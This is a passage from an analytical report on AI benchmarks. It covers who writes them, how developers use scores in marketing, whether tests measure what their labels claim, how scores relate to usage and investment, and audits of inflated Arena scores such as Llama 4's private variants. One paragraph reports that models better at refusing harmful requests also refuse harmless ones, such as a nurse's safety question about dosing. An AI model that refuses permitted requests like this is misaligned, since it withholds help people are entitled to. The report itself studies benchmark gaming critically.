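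Even by the lower count, mathematics gets more attention than most users' work would justify. But during 2025, developers reported fewer tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and more tests of agents. All 12 benchmarks of "strategic planning", in which a model has to work out and carry out the steps towards a goal, dated from that year. The shift brings the tests closer to the longer jobs that people now give these products. One year of data is too little to establish a trend, though, and the dating isn't perfect. The study counts SWE-bench Verified as the most widely adopted new benchmark of 2025, but OpenAI released it in August 2024.

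Companies are also writing more of the tests. Across all the benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%, and industry's share was 64.5% among those that Western developers used. Developers reported their models' scores on 36 benchmarks that they had created, alone or with others, and 19 of these were new in 2025. OpenAI reported ten of its own. The percentages count authors, so a test with hundreds of contributors affects them far more than a test with three. The sample includes older tests only if developers still reported them in 2025, so it is a poor guide to who wrote benchmarks in earlier years.

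A developer that writes its own test can choose questions that suit its model, one of the temptations Esposito and Zhang describe. But it may also know better than a university what its customers ask for. In GDPval, one of OpenAI's tests in the sample, professionals judge finished work, which is closer to a user outcome than any mathematics contest.

### Scores as marketing

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks in release announcements less as standard measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. Their evidence for this varies in strength.

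They first point to the labels that developers attach to tests. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that included it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, Alibaba under "text", and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". These labels could easily mislead a casual reader about what the score means, though someone who knows the test can ignore them because the score is the same under any heading.

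A second piece of evidence is the popularity of tests presented as measures of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches skilled people on most tasks. Nearly three-quarters of releases included at least one of the five most popular general tests. These five include MMMU and MMLU-Pro, whose creators say they want to measure progress towards AGI. Baack and colleagues argue that developers who report such tests are hinting that their models can replace workers. They may be right, but developers can use a test for a different purpose than its creators intended. GPQA's creators wanted it for experiments on checking answers that even experts find hard to verify, while developers mostly use it as a hard science exam.

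Developers also seem to keep reporting a test after its quality is criticised. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the test's appearances in announcements came after that report. Chemistry and biology make up only about 18% of the exam, so if the same error rate applies to all their questions, errors in those subjects make about 5% of the exam's answers wrong. That matters a great deal when two models are a point apart, but little when one scores 20% and the other 40%.

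Researchers would need developers' unpublished results to show that developers choose tests that make their models look good. The public record is the same whether a developer drops a test because its new model did badly or because every model now gets full marks. The suspicion is reasonable, since some developers have reported selectively on Arena, but the study shows only that developers choose and label tests inconsistently enough to make comparison difficult. A score can also be accurate even if the developer published it to impress customers.

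### Looking for outcome measures

None of the 22 categories covers what happens to a model's users. But Baack and colleagues recorded only benchmarks, so their data would leave out any outcome measure in an announcement, such as the hours customers saved each week. No published study seems to have counted outcome measures in announcements or system cards, so the evidence on how rare they are is indirect.

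The broadest source is an annual index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took the main model of each of 13 companies as of May 2025 and asked 100 yes-or-no questions about what the company discloses about the model and its use. Seven of the companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. The companies could then dispute their scores.

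| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| An assessment of the model's benefits | at most 9 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 |

The nine in the second row is an upper limit. The question about benefits is one of seven on a model's impact, and four companies (Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI) scored zero on all seven. The average score on the impact questions was only 29%, so the true number could be well below nine. The other six questions cover things like the number of monthly users and the largest government contracts, so a company could score well on impact without measuring what any user gained. Even the benefits question, as worded, doesn't require data from users.

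Some companies may have no data on outcomes to disclose. The index gives credit to a company for explaining that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers, sell mainly to businesses and said they lack information from their customers about how, and how much, people use their models. A developer whose model runs inside a bank's own software may never find out whether the bank's staff made fewer mistakes. Anthropic, by contrast, has published analyses of what people use its Claude models for, though what people ask for doesn't show whether they got it.

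The index is less useful for judging whether companies are becoming more secretive, because its questions and the companies it covers changed between 2024 and 2025. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, left only nine unchanged, made several stricter and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba. The average score fell from 58 to 41, which they describe as a deterioration. Some of the fall is real, since companies stopped disclosing certain facts they had published before, but we can't tell how much from the averages.

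The other large study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), rated 186 of developers' release reports on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A report scored 0 on a topic it didn't mention and 3 if it described an evaluation in enough detail for readers to understand the result. The researchers deliberately excluded effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in inequality or trust, so the study didn't cover user outcomes.

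Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outside researchers averaged 2.64. The method probably explains part of this gap. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each topic, so those studies nearly always covered it, whereas a release report could score zero on all seven topics. Some zeros are still informative. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers, which outsiders can hardly study without the developer's help. Outside researchers can study user outcomes by recruiting people and running trials, but only the developer and its customers have records of what happens in everyday use.

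### Whether the labels match the tests

Buyers who have only test scores need those scores at least to measure what the announcement claims. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks found that this is often uncertain. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), more than half had a contested definition of what they were testing, or none, and a little under half gave neither an argument nor evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to. Branford and Kraft's conclusion that many benchmarks are largely useless goes too far, because a test can do so even if its creators never checked.

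In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that separated the models well enough and gave usable results. They then applied psychologists' check for construct validity by comparing how the benchmarks ranked the models. They measured agreement with a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

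Capability tests passed only half of this check. Scores on reasoning tests agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with scores on knowledge tests, and only summarisation was distinct. In a second analysis, which used individual questions, the researchers hid a fifth of the models' results and predicted them first from one ability score per model, then from a separate score for each model on each test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.012 for pairs of capability tests with the same label, and by 0.011 for a knowledge test paired with a reasoning test.

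A developer that lists scores for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension may therefore be reporting much the same thing three times. If most capability tests measure a general ability, buyers can probably expect a model that does well on them to do well on similar untested tasks. The inconsistent labels on LiveCodeBench would also matter less, although Desai and colleagues had no category for programming. But their models ranged from tiny ones to some of the largest available, and almost any test can distinguish a tiny model from a huge one. A buyer usually chooses among a few strong models, and the rankings of those models may vary more from test to test.

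Rankings from safety tests correlated much less. Two tests meant to measure bias, or two meant to measure the refusal of harmful requests, often produced rankings with a correlation near or below zero. Desai and colleagues note that "bias" may cover several unrelated things, so they don't treat the low correlations as proof that the tests are bad. Scoring also matters, since tests that use a language model as the judge resembled one another more than tests that shared a subject.

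BBQ, a well-known test of bias, shows how a benchmark's label can mislead. In one question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Developers who report only BBQ may be presenting a more capable model as a fairer one.

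Models that are better at refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A developer that reports only how often its model refuses harmful requests leaves out how often it refuses harmless ones, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose in order to avoid it.

### One try and many

A single score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 97% of a test's questions correctly on one try. The first always fails the same 3% of questions and answers the rest correctly every time. The second has an independent 3% chance of failing any question on each try, so it answers a given question correctly five times in a row only about 86% of the time (0.97 to the fifth power).

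Both models have the same single-try score, which may be all that matters to a person who asks one question. But a firm that runs the same check on every contract should also care about consistency, because a method that works with the second model one day may fail the next.

Consistency is still a property of the model and not a user outcome, but a developer can measure it cheaply by rerunning its tests with small changes, without recruiting users. The cost of studying people therefore can't explain why a developer leaves consistency out of an announcement.

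### What developers keep to themselves

Readers can't tell from a release announcement whether the developer has studied its users carefully and kept the results private or has never studied them. The published scores are probably also a selection from a larger set of internal tests, as Baack and colleagues point out. Documents alone don't show why a developer published one result and not another.

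Interviews give some evidence of why developers leave things out. In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers about social-impact evaluations. One interviewee from a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies stay silent on their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Others said that good methods don't exist or that they lacked the staff.

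There were only ten interviews, and none of the interviewees was explaining a decision about user outcomes, so their reasons may not all apply here. Embarrassment should be less of an obstacle to reporting hours saved than carbon emissions, at least for developers whose users do well, because hours saved would make better publicity. The lack of an agreed method is probably a bigger obstacle for user outcomes than for emissions, because a developer has to find out what its customers would have done without the product, which it doesn't need to know to calculate its electricity use.

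Developers can also stop publishing figures they know how to produce. Release reports from the third quarter of 2022 covered environmental impact in some detail, with an average score of 2.25 out of 3. By the third quarter of 2025, the average was 0.18. The mix of developers changed in between, but Reuel and colleagues also found that the same companies reported less over time.

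## Market data and interviews: whether scores win customers and capital

A developer that fills its release announcement with test scores presumably expects them to bring in customers or investors. In the effort model, b stands for this reward. Researchers can't observe it directly, but they can check whether customers spend their money on the models that score well, and ask people who choose models how much the scores matter to them.

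### Where the traffic goes

Raman and colleagues compared Arena's ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets companies' software send requests to hundreds of models. OpenRouter measures usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, which developers charge for. Between January 2025 and September 2026, models within 150 points of the Arena leader processed about 70% of the tokens.

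The 150-point band is too wide to show whether customers follow the scores closely enough to prefer the first model to the fifteenth. Under the chess convention, the leader would win about 70% of votes against a model 150 points behind, so the band includes some clearly weaker models. Raman and colleagues found an Arena rating for only 213 of the 408 models on OpenRouter. These 213 processed 71% of all tokens, or 77% in an average month, and the researchers counted the unrated models as outside the band. If the 70% of tokens reported for the band is a share of all tokens, as this method implies, models in the band processed over 90% of the tokens that went to rated models.

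Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the fiftieth-ranked model shrank by 66%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times. Customers would therefore have become more likely to pick a model near the top even if they had never heard of Arena.

Usage meanwhile spread across more developers. Raman and colleagues measured this with an "effective number", which is 4 if four developers have a quarter of the traffic each, but only 1.9 if one has 70% and the others 10% each. Between January 2025 and August 2026, it grew 2.7 times for developers and 2.4 times for models, so leading the leaderboard evidently isn't enough to win the whole market.

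None of this shows that ratings cause usage. Arena's voters and OpenRouter's customers may like the same models for the same reasons, in which case usage would rise with ratings even if no customer looked at them. A developer with more money can also spend more on training and sales, which could raise both its ratings and its usage.

OpenRouter is also an unusual part of the market. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes its customers as disproportionately young companies that build apps. Programming accounted for nearly half of OpenRouter's recent tokens, and role-play and technology for about 15% each. People who chat with a model in its developer's own app don't appear in the data. OpenRouter handled just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry processed in the second quarter of that year alone. Software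 picks the model for some OpenRouter traffic, so that traffic doesn't reflect a customer's choice.

### Equal scores, unequal sales

Demirer and colleagues compared usage with a different kind of score, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combined eight benchmarks. At the same index score, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%. Customers who chose closed models may have been paying for reliability, for a supplier they trusted with their data, or for abilities that the index doesn't measure. They may also have doubted the open-weight models' scores.

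Many customers don't choose the highest-scoring model. On both OpenRouter and Azure, at least 90% of tokens went to models well below the top of the index. Programmers used models close to the top, but people who wanted translation or role-play mostly chose much weaker ones. These users apparently don't think a few more points on the index are worth a higher price.

There is also evidence that customers favor more capable models. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had held only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. A developer that stopped improving its models would probably have lost its customers quickly. The token-weighted median index score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to the journal version of the research, which asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Its explanation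 is that firms used falling prices to buy better models instead of saving the money. Newly released models were also improving, so some of the rise would have happened even if customers had not chosen models for their capability.

*State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a model that costs 10% less has only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage than other models, but the more expensive models may simply be better. When Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model, a 10% lower price went with slightly over 10% more usage. Customers therefore seem to care a good deal about price when quality is equal. If they thought equal benchmark scores meant equal quality, we would expect them to care about as much about price when choosing between models with equal scores.

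Anthropic's Claude models show that models can sell well without a high general ranking. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20. But Anthropic had the largest share of OpenRouter traffic at one point that year, and *State of AI* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 among the most heavily used models despite their high prices.

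A more specific score would have been a better guide to what OpenRouter's customers wanted. Three Claude models were in Arena's top five for requests to process and analyse data, the category whose ranking differed most from the overall one, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was at least 0.70 in every other category and above 0.93 in a few, so the overall ranking is a reasonable guide to most kinds of request. It was a poor guide to what OpenRouter's customers wanted, perhaps because programming made up nearly half of their traffic but only about 30% of Arena's requests.

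A high score may persuade a firm to try a new model, but most firms settle on one model, and a new release may mostly keep a developer's existing customers. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that usage of new models rose fast and levelled off within weeks. That is long enough for a company to try a model on its own work but too short to learn much about lasting effects. Demirer and colleagues later found that each new version of Claude Sonnet took its traffic mainly from earlier versions. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms sent over 90% of their traffic to a single model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in a month.

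### Improving where they trail

If scores bring rewards, developers should work on the categories where they are behind. Raman and colleagues looked at 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. In each of eight Arena categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, they compared how far the old model trailed the best rival with how much the new model improved. They allowed for each developer's usual strength in the category and for general progress in it at the time.

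A gap that was 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement. If a developer trailed by 60 points in mathematics and 20 in coding, its next model would be expected to gain about 19 points more in mathematics than in coding. Some of this could be luck, because a model that gets unlucky votes will look weak at first and then appear to recover. To find out how much, the researchers split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the models separately on each. Luck alone produced about 1 point of apparent improvement per 10 points of gap, far less than 4.8.

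Another result from Raman and colleagues makes it less certain that competition explains this pattern. A gap can be large because the developer is weak or because its rival is strong. When they separated the two, improvement was associated with the developer's own weakness, and a strong rival didn't predict a better new model. Developers may read the leaderboard and fix the weaknesses it shows, or weak areas may just be the easiest to improve, with or without a leaderboard. In both cases, users benefit if the weak area is one they need.

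### Companies that rank models

OpenRouter publishes a ranking of models by tokens used, which Demirer and colleagues call influential. It makes money mainly by charging customers 5.5% on the credits they buy, or 5% of a request's usual price if they bring their own account with a developer. Apps get a 1% discount for letting OpenRouter count their traffic in the rankings.

OpenRouter also works with the developers it ranks. It offers discounts on their models and lets them test unreleased ones under cover names. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first appeared there as "Optimus Alpha". OpenRouter has little room for favouritism when it counts tokens, but a discount or a free trial can raise a model's usage and therefore its rank, and a high rank may attract more users.

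A company that compiles test scores has more discretion, because it chooses the tests. Artificial Analysis reported results on 13 benchmarks and put eight of them into its index. If such a company also sells services to the developers it ranks, it has a reason to avoid upsetting them. But its choice of tests may not change the overall ranking much. Demirer and colleagues found that scores on the underlying benchmarks were highly correlated and that a different selection was unlikely to change their results much.

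Good tests are also hard to make. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that developers know how to raise a score, though doing so is expensive, but that there is no equally clear method for designing a meaningful test of the best models. This fits Esposito and Zhang's argument that private organisations will spend too little on tests.

### What practitioners do with a score

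Unlike traffic data, interviews can show how people use scores when they choose a model. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews from September 2024 with 19 people in the United States, eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but a low score hurt a model more than a high score helped it. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

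Researchers were the most willing to rely on scores. One said that a paper whose method didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. People who worked on products wanted to know whether a model was good enough to release, and they couldn't judge that from an improvement on last month's score. A software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark, and called the questions in MMLU "awful" and often irrelevant. A senior engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people.

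Several interviewees had therefore built their own tests. One was writing benchmarks for particular industrial uses, because public ones weren't based on what end users do. A chief technology officer's company had no automated tests and checked outputs by hand, because the differences that mattered to its customers were too subtle for such tests to catch. Public scores worked best where the test closely resembled the job. In speech recognition, for example, the usual score is the share of words a system gets wrong, which is also what users care about.

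These interviews are old, and the complaints about MMLU matter less because developers have moved on to harder tests and tests of agents. The sample was also small, drawn partly from the researchers' own contacts, and made up mostly of people who build or study AI systems. A hospital manager who buys a finished product may lack the staff and data to test it, and may therefore rely more on public scores.

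Jung and colleagues suggest an alternative that takes less work than writing a new test. Their software lets a company choose the kinds of Arena request that matter to it, weight them, and see a new ranking. In their example, a firm that makes a tutoring app for teenagers leaves out software development and gives more weight to explanations suited to the audience. The new ranking is still based on votes on single answers, so it wouldn't show whether the teenagers learned anything.

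In the first half of 2026, the analyst firm Futurum Group surveyed 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. The most common measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%), according to *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase in the AI Platform Race?* These measures show how firms judge AI after buying it, so a firm could still choose a model for its scores. But the survey suggests that many buyers would be interested in outcome measures if developers published them.

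### What investors look at

Financial analysts cite benchmarks. PitchBook (2026) began its rating of how durable Anthropic's advantage would be with SWE-bench Pro, a coding test on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. But it said the real advantage was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which had $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and was hard for customers to replace. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* likewise told investors to look for better products, relationships with business customers and trusted performance, not "simply a better model".

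Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, is dated 26 October. According to the research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September. Together they spent $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each, but five customers alone accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much. Firms are unlikely to increase their spending that much on something they consider useless, so these figures are some evidence of value to customers, though they don't show whether a customer's own work improved.

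High benchmark scores don't guarantee fast growth, and Anthropic's third quarter may be an example. Its revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, which AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers disappointing by the company's standards. Mowshowitz blames a period of weaker "practical model quality" compared with rivals, and says people disliked several Claude models, including Opus 4.8, which led on SWE-bench Pro. This is one commentator's judgement, and Mowshowitz also mentions a strong new OpenAI model, customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

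Investors may also care about capability for reasons unrelated to current users. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. An investor who accepts this would want evidence that the models are getting more capable. Benchmark scores would provide some of that evidence, even if they were a poor measure of how customers benefit today.

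To measure how scores affect investment, researchers would have to separate their effect from that of other news. Private companies raise money only occasionally, so a funding round is hard to link to a particular score. A listed company's share price changes every day, so researchers can compare how it and the wider market move after an announcement. But a release announcement usually presents a new product, and perhaps new prices, along with the scores. A cleaner test would use scores that an independent tester publishes some days after the release, when investors already know about the product and its prices.

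### Paying for results

Buyers who can't judge a model's quality in advance could pay only for the tasks it completes successfully. A model's list price is a poor guide to the cost of a finished job. On 17 July 2026, list prices for seven leading models ranged from $4.25 to $50 per million output tokens, but PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the cost of a task depends far more on how many steps the model takes and how often it fails than on list price.

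In an invented example, a buyer is choosing between a cheap model that costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and an expensive one that costs $0.60 and succeeds 90% of the time. Each failure takes $5 of an employee's time to fix. A hundred tasks cost $270 with the cheap model ($20 for attempts and $250 for repairs) and $110 with the expensive one ($60 and $50). A benchmark that correctly predicts which model fails less often could therefore save this buyer $160 per hundred tasks.

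Some contracts for customer-service software charge per resolved case, which shifts the cost of failure to the supplier. At $1 per resolved case, a product that resolves 70 cases out of 100 instead of 60 earns $70 instead of $60. The supplier therefore gains from any improvement that resolves more cases, such as asking customers for a missing order number, whether or not a benchmark would measure it. In the effort model, such a contract raises g, the reward for work that tests don't measure.

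The contract still needs a definition of "resolved". If a case counts as resolved when the customer stops replying, the supplier also gets paid for customers who gave up. Per-case pricing therefore works much better for frequent, short jobs whose results soon become clear, such as changing a delivery address, than for a law firm's contract reviews.

### Spending ahead of profits

Firms are spending more on AI without necessarily seeing a financial benefit. A survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, found that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that AI had cut costs by less than 10% at 40% of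 them, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

Rising scores do not seem to have led more companies to report an effect on profit, but this is weak evidence that the models don't help. The 37% is a share of companies, so it would stay the same if the effect doubled at every company that already had one. A saving of 8% falls into Bain's lower group but could be worth millions to a large company. Many firms can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed during the year. If competition forces a law firm to pass its savings on to clients, its profit may stay the same even though its clerks finish each contract an hour sooner.

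## Audits: how developers raise their scores

If scores help developers win customers and capital, developers have a reason to raise them in any way they can. The most useful way is to build a better model. A developer can also train its model specifically for the kind of task in a test (narrow training), try many versions and publish only the best result (selection), or deceive the people who rely on the score (fraud). A leaderboard doesn't show which of these methods raised a score. Auditors have investigated how developers achieved some of the best-known scores, including those on Arena and on the coding test SWE-bench Verified.

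### Llama 4 on Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models. One of them, Maverick, ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the ranked version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", wasn't the one people could download. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users quickly noticed that the public version didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on Arena.

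In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), Arena described Meta's entry as a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers. It also added the public version of the model to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

Meta had openly labelled its entry experimental, which makes fraud hard to establish, and voters did prefer its answers. But a company that downloaded Maverick because of its rank got a different model from the one voters had rated.

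### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed how much testing developers did before a model appeared in the ranking. The paper combined data on about 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. In March 2025 alone, Meta had 27 unannounced variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March. Arena privately told developers how their variants had done, and the developers could then release whichever they liked.

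The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't show whether Meta chose its entry by score or how much it gained. They also weren't neutral, since many worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. They disclose this in the paper. Arena's reply disputed many of the paper's other claims, but not the 27 variants.

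| Criticism | Arena's reply | How the two fit together |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing can add about 100 points | The figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | The paper itself gives two figures that don't agree, 100 points from 10 variants and 50 points from 20 |
| Two identical copies of a model scored 1,069 and 1,052 | The margins of error overlap | Both are right, because luck of this size is what a developer gains by choosing |
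| Large developers got special treatment | Any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and Cohere tested nine | The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories, which may not have known they could ask |
| The policy was unstated | Arena published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 | Arena also promised to state explicitly, in future, that developers may test several variants |
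| Fully open-source models got about 9% of the data | Open models got 40.9% | The paper's figures for open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly counted different groups |
| Training on Arena data can more than double a model's win rate | The experiment used a fixed set of 500 requests and a language model as judge | The result applies to that test and may not carry over to human voters |

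Arena also defended showing some models more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the small developer Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is reasonable for a free service, but it also gives the leading developers more examples of what voters ask. These examples are useful because some requests recur. Of those sent in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

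Retired models are a less obvious problem. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of requests in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would never get full credit for it. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

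In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this doesn't solve the problem, because the developer can release whichever variant scored highest. Willison wanted a note beside each leading model listing how many variants its developer had tried and what each one scored.

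Arena now has stricter rules about what a developer releases. Under the rules as updated in April 2026, a developer that wants a published score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must give the public access within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that the developer must give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days. Had these rules applied in April 2025, Meta couldn't have kept second place with a model it didn't release, but it could still have tried 27 variants and released the highest-scoring one.

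### What the best of many is worth

To see how much a developer gains from luck alone, suppose it enters n variants that are all equally good. Each variant's measured score is its true score plus random error with a standard error of s points. The average excess of the highest score over the true one is

s × ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(n−1) dz.

Here φ(z) is the bell curve, which gives the relative chance that one variant's error is z standard errors, and Φ(z) is the chance that another variant's error is smaller. The power is n − 1 because the other n − 1 variants must all have smaller errors for that variant to come top. The factor n is there because any of the variants could come top.

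With a standard error of 10 points, one variant has only about a 7% chance of scoring more than 15 points too high. Among ten variants, the chance that at least one does so is 50% (1 − 0.933 to the tenth power). The formula gives these averages:

| Variants tested | Average excess, standard error of 10 points | Average excess, standard error of 6.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
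| 10 | 15.4 | 9.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 14.2 |

For a model that wins about half its contests against opponents of known strength, the standard error under the chess convention is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is about 10 points for 1,200 votes and 6.3 points for 3,000. The last row of the table is therefore close to Arena's own estimate of 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The identical copies that Cohere entered had margins of error of around 21 points either way, which implies a standard error slightly above 10.

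A lead of 20 points means winning only 53% of votes, so it hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot, but it matters more for the ranking. In Arena's sample from July 2025, neighboring models in the top ten were about 7 points apart on average, so a 20-point gain would move a model up roughly three places. Four models ranked between Cohere's two identical copies of one model.

As new votes come in, luck adds less to a variant's score. If the variant has 2,000 votes from private testing and collects 2,000 more after release, and Arena weights all of them equally, half the excess remains. After 18,000 new votes, a tenth remains. Selection is therefore most useful to a developer around the launch, when the press and customers are paying most attention. In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000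 new votes had come in.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, rightly objects that real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the best one is partly a genuine improvement. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the error, the best of 27 will score about 28 points above the average variant, with 14 points from luck and 14 from real differences. But a higher true score means only that voters prefer the variant. If developers test variants that differ in tone or use of emoji, they will select the style that voters like, as seems to have happened with Llama 4.

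### Copies on the public leaderboard

Developers would still have an incentive to enter more models if private tests stopped. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies developers that openly enter several copies of the same model. It assumes that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts and that developers want one of their models to rank first, either overall or in a group such as open-weight or cheap models.

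A copy gives the developer another chance at a high score, because a different random set of voters judges it. It also competes with every model already on the leaderboard, which may help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues prove that this competitive effect shrinks as votes accumulate, and that copying benefits a developer whose model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first. If four developers each have one equally good model, for example, each has a 25% chance. If one developer adds a copy, its chance rises to 40% (two of five). If all four do, each developer's chance returns to 25%, and Arena has to spread its votes over twice as many models.

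These conditions are common on Arena. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the leading model won only 58% of its contests against the 20th-ranked model, so a little luck could change a model's rank by many places.

Under the proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer ranks its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model, A and B, and ranks A first. If A scores higher, nothing changes. If B scores higher by luck, its score drops to A's. Either way, the developer's best score is A's, the same as if it had entered A alone. The overall ranking also becomes more accurate when developers know which of their models is better, as they usually should.

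The method assumes that everything a developer enters is public, so it wouldn't stop a developer from testing 27 variants in private and entering one. To prevent this, Arena would have to publish every private score, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends, or discard votes cast before the developer chose which variant to enter.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Scores on a test with fixed answers don't depend on votes, but the test can fail in other ways. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug report and writes a fix, and hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and removed the faulty ones they found.

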